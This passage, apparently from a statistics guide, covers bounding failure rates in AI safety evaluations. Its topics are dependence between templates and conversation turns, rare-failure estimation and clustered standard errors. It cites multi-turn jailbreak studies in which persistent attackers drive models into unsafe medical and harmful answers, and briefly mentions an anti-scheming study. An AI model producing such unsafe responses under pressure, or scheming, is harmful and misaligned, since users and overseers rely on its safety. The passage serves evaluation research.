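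Repeating a fixed set of prompts every day also helps evaluators detect smaller changes in the failure rate, because the differences in difficulty between prompts cancel. Suppose the failure rate is 10% and evaluators run 200 prompts a day. With new independent prompts each day, the difference between two days has a standard error of 3.0 points. If they repeat the same prompts and the runs of a prompt have a correlation of 0.74, as Zhou and colleagues found for a typical model on coding problems, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

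### Checks on the order, and what they miss

Evaluators can start with the *running rate*, the share of failures among all items so far. In the five-category test, it is 1.75% after 800 items and climbs to 7.4% over the last 200, which is an obvious warning. Smaller changes near the end are much harder to see. If the failure rate doubles from 10% to 20% for the last 100 of 1,000 items, the running rate only rises from 10% to 11%.

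Such a change is easier to see in the failure rates of separate stretches. If each of ten stretches has 100 independent items and the failure rate is 10%, the stretches' rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A final stretch at 20% would therefore be more than three standard deviations above the average.

Dependence makes this comparison much weaker. If the running example is sorted by template and evaluators compare the first 500 items with the last 500, each half contains ten templates. If the templates are random draws, the difference in failure rate between the halves has a standard error of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for independent items. Rates of 5% and 15% would then be only 1.6 standard errors apart, so chance differences between templates could plausibly explain the gap. An update to the model halfway through could also explain it, and evaluators cannot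 tell which is right from the outcomes alone.

The correlation between items at increasing distances gives further evidence. In the running example, it falls from about 0.2 to zero over the length of a template. In the five-category test, it starts at about 0.19 but is still about 0.15 at a distance of 50. A correlation that levels off, or a bound that keeps rising with the block length as in the five-category table, suggests that the mean is shifting. Casini and colleagues point out that very long-lasting dependence produces the same pattern. One test is rarely enough to tell the two apart.

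The most informative check is to recompute the standard error with the items in several orders: as saved, by time of run, by template, by hazard, and after a few hundred random shuffles. The shuffles show what the block variance would be if order did not matter. If the variance in the saved order is higher than in 95% of the shuffles, either neighbouring items depend on each other or the failure rate changes along the file. In the running example, the variance is about 7 times as high when the items are sorted by template as when they are shuffled, so a bound for new templates has to account for differences between templates.

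If a file lists each item's template, evaluators can measure the differences between templates without relying on the order of the items. Lin and colleagues do this for the subjects in MMLU. They split each subject's questions into two random halves, compute the accuracy in each half, and correlate the two accuracies across the subjects in a domain such as the humanities. Averaged over 500 splits, the correlations range from 0.66 to 0.95 across models and domains, so most of the differences between subjects are stable. In the running example, where each half of a template has 25 items, the expected correlation is about 0.86.

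A shuffled file passes every check based on position. Its stretches have similar failure rates, its correlations are close to zero at all distances, and its bound hardly changes with the block length. This holds whether the file has 1,000 independent prompts or 20 templates in random order, although the correct standard errors for new templates are 0.95 and 3.1 points respectively. Lin and colleagues caution that one finite run of a benchmark cannot prove that its items are exchangeable. Even exchangeable items can have a shared component of any size.

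No ordering of the items reveals influences that affect the whole test either, such as a lenient judge or a style shared by all the templates. Evaluators need a second judge or templates from another team to find those.

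## Conversations, where earlier turns change later ones

Evaluators can't reorder the turns of a conversation as they can the prompts in a benchmark, because each response depends on the earlier turns. If every turn counts as an item, both conditions for block subsampling may fail. The chance of an unsafe response changes with the turn number, so the items are not stationary. An unsafe response also stays in the conversation's history and can make further ones more likely, so the dependence may not fade before the conversation ends.

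### How failure changes with the turn number

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, measured both effects on 500 medical scenarios. In each, a user with a serious condition announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice, then rephrases the request twice, for example as a hypothetical question. The user's three messages are the same for every model. Across 4,000 conversations with eight models, 26.4% of responses were unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. After an unsafe second response, 74% of third responses were also unsafe, compared with 12% after a safe one. For GPT-5.4 alone the figures are 74% and 15%, so the gap does not come only from pooling strong and weak models.

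Safety can decline further in much longer conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent attacker, and kept scoring responses after the first failure. Between 85% and 100% of first responses were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth responses and 15% to 44% of fifty-first responses.

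Other benchmarks also show safety declining as a conversation goes on. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical test, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. *SafeMT* (2025) found more harmful responses in longer dialogues for models that take images as well as text. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) followed 14 models as users with harmless intentions explained what they wanted. Models that flatly refused at the first turn ended up about as harmful as the rest.

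### Failures per turn and per conversation

The *per-turn rate* is the share of all responses that are unsafe. It suits claims about volume, such as how much harmful text a service produces or how many responses a filter must catch. The *per-conversation rate* is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe response. It suits claims about harms that a single unsafe response can cause, for example that an attacker cannot get instructions for a weapon, or that the model will not encourage a user in crisis to self-harm.

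In TAF-MED, the per-turn rate was 47.5% and the per-conversation rate was 71.6%. The per-conversation rate cannot be calculated from the per-turn rate. If the three turns had been independent, with the same unsafe rates, 87% of conversations would have contained a failure. Failures raise the per-conversation rate less when they cluster in the same conversations than when they are spread out.

Testing only first responses can also rank models in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe at the first turn in 25.8% of conversations, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Over all three turns, the per-conversation rates were 97.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

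A per-conversation failure rate is hard to interpret without the conversation length. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions in 1,300 settings, with separate dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns. The average share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.8% at one turn to 19.7% at three, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. The failure rate at the first turn also depended on the planned length. Of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, 16% went wrong at turn 1. That is about 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues, about half the rate in the one-turn dialogues. Perhaps the simulated user applies more pressure in its first message when it has only one.

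Extrapolating from short conversations is also risky, so a claim about 20-turn conversations needs a test with 20-turn conversations. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, calculate that if each turn is safe with probability 0.95 and the probabilities simply multiply, only 36% of 20-turn conversations stay safe throughout. Their results show that multiplying works for some models but not others. Under attacks that escalate gradually, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials and 62% of ten-turn trials, close to the 61% (0.78²) that multiplying predicts. The older LLaMA-2-7B-Chat stayed safe in 55% of five-turn trials and 22% of 20-turn trials, where multiplying predicts 9%. These figures are rough because there were 100 trials per length.

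### A conversation that stays unsafe after its first failure

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a first failure at each of 20 turns, and every turn after the first failure is also unsafe. An evaluator runs 100 independent conversations, for a total of 2,000 turns.

1. Turn t is unsafe if the first failure came at turn t or earlier, which has probability 1 − 0.98ᵗ. This is 2% at turn 1, 18% at turn 10 and 33% at turn 20.
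2. The average over the 20 turns, and so the per-turn rate, is 18.6%. The per-conversation rate is 33%.
3. About 67% of conversations have no unsafe turns. In the others, the unsafe share is anything from 5% to 100%. Over all conversations, this share has a standard deviation of 31.1 percentage points.
4. The average of 100 independent conversations therefore has a standard error of 31.1/√100, or 3.1 points.
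5. The formula for 2,000 independent turns gives √(0.186 × 0.814/2,000), or 0.87 points.

The design effect is (3.1/0.87)², or about 12.8 with unrounded inputs, so the 2,000 turns give about as much precision as 156 independent ones. Turns 10 and 20 of the same conversation have a correlation of 0.67. The dependence ends only because a new conversation starts with an empty history.

Now suppose the evaluator saves the conversations one after another and applies block subsampling to the turns. The table shows the typical result of the variance form, corrected for centring. As before, the last column assumes the variance estimate always equals its average.

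| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% upper bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns treated as independent | 0.87 | 20.0% | 68% |
| Blocks of 5 turns | 1.8 | 21.5% | 83% |
| Blocks of 10 turns | 2.3 | 22.3% | 89% |
| Blocks of 20 turns, starting anywhere | 2.7 | 23.0% | 92% |
| Whole conversations | 3.1 | 23.7% | 95% |

Blocks of 5 or 10 turns are too short to contain a failure that lasts 15 turns. Blocks of 20 turns are long enough, but 19 out of 20 of them straddle two conversations, which lowers the estimate just as straddling two templates did. If the test software saves the first turn of every conversation, followed by the second turn of every conversation, and so on, each block of 20 contains turns from 20 different conversations and the standard error drops to about 1.2 points.

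Using whole conversations as blocks solves both problems. Each conversation contains every turn number once, so all conversations have the same expected rate even though the risk rises from turn to turn. The calculation is the same as with whole templates, and it works for any pattern of dependence within a conversation, as long as the conversations are independent of each other. (With only a few conversations, the bound also needs a small-sample correction.)

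The quantile form fails here for the same reason it fails with the five hazard categories, since most conversations have no failures. Its bound is typically 20.4% at any confidence level from 95% to 99%.

The per-conversation rate is easier to bound because each conversation has a single outcome, safe or unsafe. For a rate of 33.2%, the standard error is √(0.332 × 0.668/100), or 4.7 points, and the 95% upper bound is 41.0%.

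Real conversations are usually less extreme. In TAF-MED, 20% of the conversations that were unsafe at the second turn returned to a fully safe response at the third. The published counts for GPT-5.4 give a design effect of about 1.5 for the per-turn rate, compared with a maximum of 3 for three turns. The design effect can be larger in longer conversations.

The constant 2% risk is also a simplification. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 episodes of up to 20 steps in which an agent could take a small reward immediately or wait for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as failure and ended the episode. The results show how uneven the risk can be, although this isn't a safety test. In total, 17.6% of agents failed, and 6.2% failed at the first step. A constant risk with the same total would have been about 1% per step.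 The calculation with whole conversations doesn't assume a constant risk.

### What the correction changes in practice

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied the effect of treating turns as independent, using 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and four AI platforms, with 11,639 pairs of a user message and a response. A language model labelled the responses, for example as manipulative or not, and Schessl tested whether 66 numerical measures of the text correlated with the labels. The average correlation between a measure's values at neighbouring turns ranged from −0.39, for a measure of change from turn to turn, to 0.92, for a running total.

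Schessl ran 113 tests. With turns treated as independent, 65 associations were significant after a correction for multiple testing. When the analysis allowed for dependence, 35 of these remained significant and 46.2% were lost. One measure had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over 11,395 turn pairs, which would be very strong evidence of an association if the turns were independent, but resampling whole conversations gave a p-value of 0.059. The lost findings are not all false, because the corrected test also has less power to detect real associations.

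Schessl used two corrections, a formula based on the correlation between neighbouring turns and a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations. The formula alone would have kept all 65 findings. The bootstrap removed 30 of them because it also accounts for lasting differences between conversations, which made up about 40% of the variation in the manipulation label. An evaluator choosing blocks therefore can't conclude that turns are nearly independent just because neighbouring turns show little correlation.

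Schessl repeated the analysis on three public collections of conversations between people. The analysis lost 0 of 23 findings in DailyDialog, 0 of 11 in MELD and 1 of 19 in Switchboard. These collections each have at least a thousand conversations, and their labels hardly persist from one utterance to the next. In a fourth collection, 133 transcripts of counselling demonstrations, resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances widened the confidence intervals for 24 correlations by a median factor of 1.7 (range 0.99 to 4.0).

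The 46.2% figure is a weak guide to what would happen to a safety bound, because Schessl tested correlations rather than failure rates. The error of a correlation depends on how both the measure and the label persist across turns, whereas the error of a failure rate depends only on the outcomes. The data are also narrow, since one user supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs. A somewhat stricter version of the analysis lost 47.8% of the findings on the full data and 67.5% without that user. The case for using whole conversations rests on the variance calculation, and Schessl's results show that the difference can be large enough to change conclusions.

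### Conversations of unequal length

Schessl's conversations ranged from 5 to 507 turn pairs, with a median of 35. Because the lengths vary so much, an evaluator has to choose between the unsafe share of all responses, which gives each turn equal weight, and the average of the conversations' unsafe shares, which gives each conversation equal weight.

The turn-weighted and conversation-weighted unsafe shares can differ widely when risk rises with the turn number. If each of the 100 conversations in the 2% model instead has either 5 or 35 turns with equal probability, the expected total is still 2,000 turns. On average, 29.0% of turns are unsafe in the long conversations and 5.8% in the short ones. Weighting by turns gives 26.1%, because the long conversations supply seven-eighths of the turns, while weighting conversations equally gives 17.4%. For the same model and users, the per-conversation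 rate, which counts conversations with at least one unsafe turn, is 30.2%.

For the average over conversations, the standard error is again the standard deviation of the shares divided by the square root of their number, here 3.1 points. The turn-weighted rate is a ratio of two random totals. If conversation i has Yᵢ unsafe turns out of Mᵢ, the rate is p̂ = ΣYᵢ/ΣMᵢ, and with k conversations its standard error is approximately

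√[ k/(k − 1) × Σ(Yᵢ − p̂Mᵢ)² ] / ΣMᵢ.

Each term compares a conversation's unsafe turns with the number expected from its length. In the example, the standard error is typically 4.4 points, while the formula for independent turns gives 0.98. A few very long conversations can dominate the sum. If one conversation supplies a fifth of all turns, the rate is worth reporting with and without that conversation.

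Conversation length can also depend on the outcome, since users may give up after a refusal or carry on after a harmful answer. The ratio formula allows for this if the log includes complete conversations, but it can't correct for conversations missing from the log. Liao and colleagues, for instance, exclude dialogues that ended early because a safety filter stopped the model playing the user. If those dialogues would have produced the worst responses, the published rates are too low.

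### Shared openings and scripted attackers

Conversations that share their first turns are not independent. In their shorter experiment, Salmani and Lewis generated two responses to the opening request, two attacker messages after each response, and so on up to the sixth response. One such tree has 2,048 paths but only two first responses. They grew ten trees for each model and request, so a first-turn safety rate of 85% means 17 of 20 responses were safe. The rate at the sixth response is based on 20,480 responses, but these come from the same ten trees.

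Suppose that, in the 2% model, the 100 conversations come from 10 openings of five turns, each continued in 10 ways. If an opening already contains a failure, all 10 of its continuations are unsafe from the start. The unsafe shares of two conversations with the same opening then have a correlation of 0.57, and the standard error rises from 3.1 to 7.7 points. Each block should therefore be one opening with all its continuations.

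The same applies to shared questions. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied how long nine models kept to a correct answer under pressure. It allowed for dependence within each conversation, but all nine models faced the same 700 questions and eight types of attack. Supporting a pooled claim about new questions would require putting all conversations on a question in one block. Jamil and Schmitt do this with scenarios, resampling each one together with all eight models' conversations.

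Follow-up wording is harder to handle because the same types of follow-up recur across scenarios. In TAF-MED, the share of conversations that turned unsafe at the second turn after a safe start ranged from 21.5% when the user asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy to 79.9% when the user asked what other people take. If the seven types of follow-up are treated as a sample from a wider range of wordings, the differences between them alone give the average over types a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points. TAF-MED's published 95% interval for the overall second-turn rate is only ±1.4 points because it treats the follow-ups as fixed.

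If a single script or model plays the attacker in every conversation, the data contain no information about how other attackers would do. Liao and colleagues used one model as the user throughout. They chose it because it drew the most unsafe responses in a comparison, which is sensible for a stress test. But the bound covers only conversations with this simulated user, and the failure rate with real users could be much lower, or higher if some of them are more skilful.

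Evaluators can avoid dependence between turns by writing the earlier turns themselves and scoring only one response per conversation. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), a test of speech models, fixes the assistant's earlier responses in this way. But this method measures only how the model responds to a history it might never have produced. For example, a fixed history of polite refusals would hide the risk that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes.

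### Stopping at the first failure

Many attack tools end a conversation as soon as the attack succeeds, which leaves the per-conversation rate unchanged but greatly changes the per-turn rate. In the 2% model, 100 conversations that stop at the first failure contain about 1,662 turns and 33 failures, a rate of 2.0%. If the conversations continue, the rate is 18.6%. A per-turn rate therefore can't be interpreted unless the evaluator says what happened after a failure.

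The 2.0% is an estimate of the *hazard*, the chance of a first failure at a turn given that all earlier turns were safe. The formula for independent turns is correct for the hazard in this example, because every turn that takes place has a 2% risk whatever happened before, and it gives a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. If some conversations are riskier than others, the formula no longer holds in general, and resampling whole conversations is safer.

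The hazards at successive turns also give the per-conversation failure rate for a chosen length. Li and colleagues use the standard relation, in which the chance of no failure through turn t is the product of (1 − hazard) over turns 1 to t. This helps when some conversations end early without a failure. Suppose half the conversations in the 2% model stop after 10 turns for reasons unrelated to safety. The share of conversations with a failure is then 25.8%, which is too low for 20-turn conversations. The *Kaplan–Meier* method estimates the hazard at each turn from the conversations still running, then multiplies the (1 − hazard) values. The chance of no failure is 0.817 over the first 10 turns and the same over the next 10, so the estimated failure rate is 1 − 0.817², or the correct 33%. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this method to the first unsafe turn in dialogues of up to 10 turns.

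Kaplan–Meier fails if conversations tend to end just before they would have gone wrong, for instance because a filter closes them or a frustrated attacker gives up on the hardest targets. A hazard averaged over models can also mislead. In the seven-turn dialogues of Liao and colleagues, the published shares imply a hazard of about 5% at turn 1, 6% at turns 2 and 3, 5% at turns 4 and 5, and 3% at turns 6 and 7. The weakest models had already failed in many of their dialogues, so the later turns came increasingly from the strongest ones. This could lower the average hazard even if no model became safer as the conversation went on.

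## When failures are rare or none are seen

In the tests with five hazard categories and with 20-turn conversations, many blocks had no failures, so the quantile form of the bound hardly depended on the confidence level. This problem gets worse as failures become rarer, and evaluators of a well-behaved model often find few failures or none.

### A ceiling on the quantile bound

In both of those tests, c(α) was the deviation of a block with no failures, −√b × p̂. No block can have fewer failures than that, so in any test the quantile bound is at most

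p̂ × (1 + √(b/n)).

With the divisor √n − √b, which Politis and colleagues introduced in 2001, the ceiling is p̂/(1 − √(b/n)).

Suppose a test of 1,000 items has 3 failures and the evaluator uses blocks of 50. The subsampling bound is then at most 0.37%, or 0.39% with the 2001 divisor. The exact binomial bound for independent items is about 0.77%, which is the failure rate that would produce 3 or fewer failures 5% of the time. If the items depend on each other, the correct bound is usually higher still.

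The quantile bound in this test always equals its ceiling of 0.37%. Each of the three failures lies in at most 50 of the 951 blocks, so at least 801 blocks have no failures. The bound is therefore the same at a stated confidence level of 20%, 95% or 99.9%.

The table shows how often the 95% bound would hold for 1,000 independent items and blocks of 50. The exact binomial bound has at least 95% coverage in every row.

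| True failure rate | Expected failures in the test | Coverage of the quantile bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 58% |
| 1% | 10 | 67% |
| 2% | 20 | 78% |

### How many failures a block needs

The ceiling limits the margin above p̂ to p̂√(b/n). A correct 95% margin is about 1.645 × √(Dp(1 − p)/n), where D is the design effect. Replacing p̂ with p, treating 1 − p as 1 and squaring both margins shows that the ceiling leaves enough room only if

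b × p ≥ 1.645² × D, or about 2.7 × D.

The left side of the condition is the expected number of failures in a block. For a 99% bound, the multiplier is 5.4 instead of 2.7. If the condition isn't met, the bound will be too low in a typical test, and it may still be inaccurate when the condition is met.

The earlier log of 50,000 responses just meets the condition. At a failure rate of 2%, a block of 500 responses has 10 failures on average, and the condition requires at least 8.1 when D is 3. If the failure rate were 0.2% and D were the same, each block would need about 4,000 responses.

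In the running example, with a failure rate of 10% and a D of 10.8, blocks of 50 and 100 items are far too small. Even after allowing for the factor 1 − p, a block would need about 26 failures, and so more than 260 of the 1,000 items. The ceiling is 12.2% for blocks of 50 and 13.2% for blocks of 100, while the correct bound is 15.1%. The fixed-b correction can't raise the ceiling, because it takes a lower quantile and no deviation lies below the lowest one. The corrected bounds of 14.4% and 15.2% given earlier assumed roughly normal block deviations, so the quantile method could not reach them in this test.

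The condition also implies a minimum number of failures for the whole test, which is about 54 × D if each block is a twentieth of the test. That is 54 failures for independent items and several hundred for many templated benchmarks, far more than a developer hopes to see.

### Valid for each rate, but not for all rates at once

These results don't contradict the theorem behind the method, which assumes that the failure rate stays fixed as the test grows. If the rate is above zero, the blocks eventually contain enough failures. With independent items and blocks one-twentieth as long as the test, this takes about 18,000 items if the rate is 0.3% and 180,000 if it is 0.03%. But no test is long enough for every possible rate, and the evaluator doesn't know the rate in advance.

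A method is *uniformly valid* if, in long enough tests, its coverage is close to or above the stated level for every possible rate at once. Romano and Shaikh (2012), in *On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap*, reduce this to one main requirement for independent data. The scaled error must have nearly the same distribution in a sample of b items as in a sample of n items, and the gap between the two distributions must shrink to zero even for the least favourable rate. They also prove that if this requirement fails, uniform coverage fails at some confidence level.

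Block subsampling requires a block to behave like a small copy of the full test. When failures are rare, it doesn't, even though the block's items come from the same process. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a test of 1,000 independent items has about a 5% chance of containing no failures, while a block of 50 has an 86% chance.

Romano and Shaikh give an example for the bootstrap with a success rate close to 1. Its mirror image applies to a failure rate close to 0, and to subsampling as well:

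1. For a test of n items, choose a true rate so low that the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − δ, where δ is a small number.
2. If there are no failures, every block has a rate of zero, so every block deviation is zero.
3. The upper bound is then zero, which is below the true rate.
4. The coverage is therefore at most δ, and δ can be as close to zero as one likes.

With 1,000 items and a true rate of 0.005%, coverage is about 5%. At that rate, a service with ten million similar requests a day would have about 500 failures a day, though a developer might not care about the difference between 0% and 0.005%.

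Their condition for averages requires that outcomes many standard deviations from the mean contribute little to the variance, whatever the true rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a failure (an outcome of 1) lies about 32 standard deviations above the mean, and failures account for 99.9% of the variance.

Romano and Shaikh note that the bootstrap has uniform coverage if the rate stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. An evaluator can't use this result to support a claim that failures are rare, because it requires assuming that the failure rate isn't close to 0.

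### Corrections for parameters near a boundary

In *The Limit of Finite Sample Size and a Problem with Subsampling*, Andrews and Guggenberger (2005) also study the worst case over all parameter values. They define the *asymptotic size* of a test as the limit, as n grows, of its highest rate of false rejections. For a confidence bound, the equivalent is the limit of its lowest coverage. They emphasise that at every sample size, however large, there can be parameter values for which the method fails.

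One of their examples is a regression coefficient that can't be negative, with any negative estimate replaced by zero. The subsampling upper bound for this coefficient has a worst-case coverage of 50% at a stated level of 95%. Estimates from blocks are noisier than the estimate from the full data, so a small positive coefficient looks like zero in a block. If it were zero, the estimate could never be too low, and the bound would need no margin. The blocks therefore give a margin of zero, but the full estimate is too low about half the time. Similarly, when the whole test has many failures but each block has few, the upper bound on the failure rate is barely above p̂, which is itself too low about half the time.

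*Hybrid and Size-Corrected Subsampling Methods* (Andrews and Guggenberger, 2009) gives two corrections. The hybrid method divides the error by its estimated standard error, then uses the larger of the critical value from the blocks and the usual one from the normal curve, such as 1.645. Size correction makes the critical value strict enough for the worst case. *Applications of Subsampling, Hybrid, and Size-Correction Methods* (Andrews and Guggenberger, 2007) reports that hybrid intervals have the correct asymptotic size for a regression parameter near a lower boundary.

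The hybrid idea helps a little when failures are rare. With 3 failures in 1,000 independent items, using at least the normal margin raises the bound from 0.37% to 0.58%, still well below 0.77%. When a test has no failures, neither correction helps, because the estimated standard error is zero and multiplying it by any finite critical value gives a margin of zero. The proofs also require a positive standard error in every block, which a block without failures doesn't have. The corrections suit estimates with roughly normal noise near a boundary, whereas a rare failure count is a small whole number.

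### The variance form and the block bootstrap

The variance form has no ceiling of this kind, but it relies on a normal curve that fits badly when there are only a few failures. The block bootstrap also has a ceiling, though a higher one than the quantile method. Its artificial tests can't have fewer than zero failures, so for an average the bound can't be much above 2p̂.

The next table compares the methods on 3 failures in 1,000 items, with blocks of 50 and no centring correction. The failures are more than 50 places apart and away from the ends of the list in one version of the test, and consecutive in the other.

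| Method | 95% bound, failures far apart | 95% bound, failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of block deviations | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| Same, divided by √n − √b | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Block bootstrap | 0.52% | 0.62% |
| Block variance and normal quantile | 0.57% | 0.79% |
| Exact bound for independent items | 0.77% | 0.77% |

The variance form and the bootstrap both adjust for the clustering, but not enough. If failures always came in threes, the three failures in a row would be a single event. The exact upper bound when one event is observed is about 4.7 events, or 14 failed items, a rate of 1.4%.

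The variance form's two errors also tend to occur together. When a test happens to contain too few failures, the observed rate is too low and the block variance usually is too, so the margin tends to be smallest when the observed rate is furthest below the true rate.

When no failures are seen, every method in the table except the exact bound gives zero, because all the block rates are zero. Drawing more bootstrap samples or changing the block length does not change this.

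### What a clean run can support

A clean run can still support a positive upper bound, but the evaluator has to supply the information about dependence. For n independent items, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. For 1,000 items, the bound is 0.30%.

If the items come from 20 templates with 50 requests each, a first approximation is to replace n with n/D. The result depends heavily on the assumed intraclass correlation ρ:

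| Assumed ρ | D | Effective sample size | 95% bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 290 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 13.9% |

A run with no failures gives no basis for choosing between these rows. The estimate of D from the blocks is then zero divided by zero. A thousand safe responses look the same whether the items are independent or all requests from the same template share one outcome.

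Even a correct value of ρ doesn't fully determine the bound. If a few templates fail about one time in five and the rest never fail, ρ is about 0.2. Fifty requests to a vulnerable template would almost certainly produce a failure, so a run with no failures mainly means that the test included no vulnerable templates, and the bound is about 3.1%. If the templates' failure rates instead follow a Beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is only about 1.4%. The 3.2% in the table is therefore fairly conservative for that ρ.

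The last row doesn't require an assumed ρ. The evaluator can count templates instead of items and bound the share of all templates that would produce at least one failure in 50 requests. None of the 20 did, so the bound on that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The per-request failure rate can't be higher than this share, because a template's chance of failing at least once in 50 requests is at least its chance of failing on any one of them. So 13.9% is also a bound on the per-request failure rate for new templates, as long as the 20 templates are independent random draws from the population in the claim.

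This last bound stays at 13.9% if the evaluator adds more requests from the same templates. To lower it to 1%, the evaluator needs 299 independently drawn templates with no failures, and one request from each is enough. For conversations, the unit is the whole conversation. If 100 independent conversations contain no failures, the bound on the per-conversation rate is 3.0%, however many turns each conversation has.

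An evaluator who wants a tighter bound from the 20 templates has to justify a value of D from other evidence. An earlier version of the model, or a similar model, may have failed often enough on the same templates to allow an estimate. That estimate may not apply to the current model. If safety training removes scattered failures but a few templates still elicit failures, ρ rises as the failure rate falls. Reporting the bound for several values of D, including the value for ρ = 1, is better than relying on one borrowed estimate.

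### Measuring very rare failures

Developers often report results of zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an anti-scheming study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, and a 0.0% result in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The paper cautions that "zero is not a rate". If the 2,800 runs were independent, the upper bound on the rate of that misbehaviour would be 0.11%.

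Their method estimates how often fine-tuning has left a specified failure in place, without waiting for it to occur naturally:

1. Combine the next-token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning, so as to reverse the effect of the fine-tuning and then go further in the same direction until failures are common.
2. Use unlabelled responses to find a level of amplification at which the logarithm of the failure rate still appears to change in a straight line.
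3. Label a batch of responses at that level. The token probabilities of the failures show how steep the line is.
4. Follow the line back to the fine-tuned model. The same batch can also give a second estimate, by weighting each failure by how much less likely it is without the amplification.

In one example, a model had learned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand ordinary runs usually contained no failures, while 1,024 amplified runs contained 124. For 37 of 41 evaluation targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled responses, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

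This is much more informative than a clean run, but an estimate that is within a factor of three in most cases is not a 95% upper bound. The line may bend outside the range where the evaluator measured it. The method also requires the full token probabilities of both models, and it estimates the failure rate for a given set of prompts. If those prompts come from 20 templates, the method does not reduce the uncertainty about how other templates would differ.

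In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They repeatedly shift the sampling budget toward partial responses that seem more likely to end in a failure, judging by the model's internal representations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It introduces a score for comparing estimates of these probabilities. The score stays finite when an estimate is exactly zero and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

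Another approach is to search for the inputs that cause failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made about 100,000 versions of each of nine maths problems by changing names and numbers. The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. These results are for maths, but rare safety failures could also be concentrated in a few wordings or requests.

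The 3/n bound still holds under such concentration if the evaluator draws every version independently at random from the full set. If the evaluator instead picks a few values and reuses them across items, the bound may not hold, because the test can miss the dangerous value however many items it has.

Kim and colleagues learn which values tend to cause failures and sample those more often. To correct for this, they weight each failure by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the new sampling. This cut the model runs needed for a given precision by a factor of up to 156. With uniform sampling, estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs. But the procedure needs some failures to learn from, so a round of sampling that finds none leaves the sampling distribution unchanged. Kim and colleagues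 report results only for combinations of model and problem with enough observed failures.

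## Methods that do not need a stationary sequence

Block methods use an item's position in the file as a proxy for what it shares with other items. Evaluators who have recorded each item's template, request and conversation can use those labels directly, and the bound then does not depend on file order.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller takes a formula from the social sciences that adds the dependence within clusters to the usual variance:

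SE² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1/n²) × Σ (Xᵢ − p̂)(Xⱼ − p̂),

where the sum covers all pairs of different items in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. With Yg failures among the mg items in cluster g, this equals the earlier ratio formula for conversations of unequal length, without its small-sample factor:

SE = √[ Σ (Yg − p̂mg)² ] / n.

Suppose four templates with five items each produce 3, 0, 1 and 0 failures. The observed rate is 20%, an average of one failure per template. The counts differ from that average by 2, −1, 0 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the standard error is √6/20, or 12.2 percentage points. The formula for independent items gives 8.9 points.

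As with whole conversations, the clusters have to be known and independent. With only a few clusters, the evaluator should multiply the variance by the small-sample factor G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) gives the general version for regressions. The evaluator should also replace 1.645 with the corresponding quantile of the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.35 for 4 clusters, 1.83 for 10, 1.73 for 20 and 1.68 for 50. In the example, the standard error rises to 14.1 points and the 95% upper bound is 53%, compared with 35% for independent items.

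Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered one was 3.05 times as large as the other on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has each maths problem in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. The formula for equal clusters then gives a ρ of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so dependence within clusters is strongest on DROP, which also has the largest clusters.

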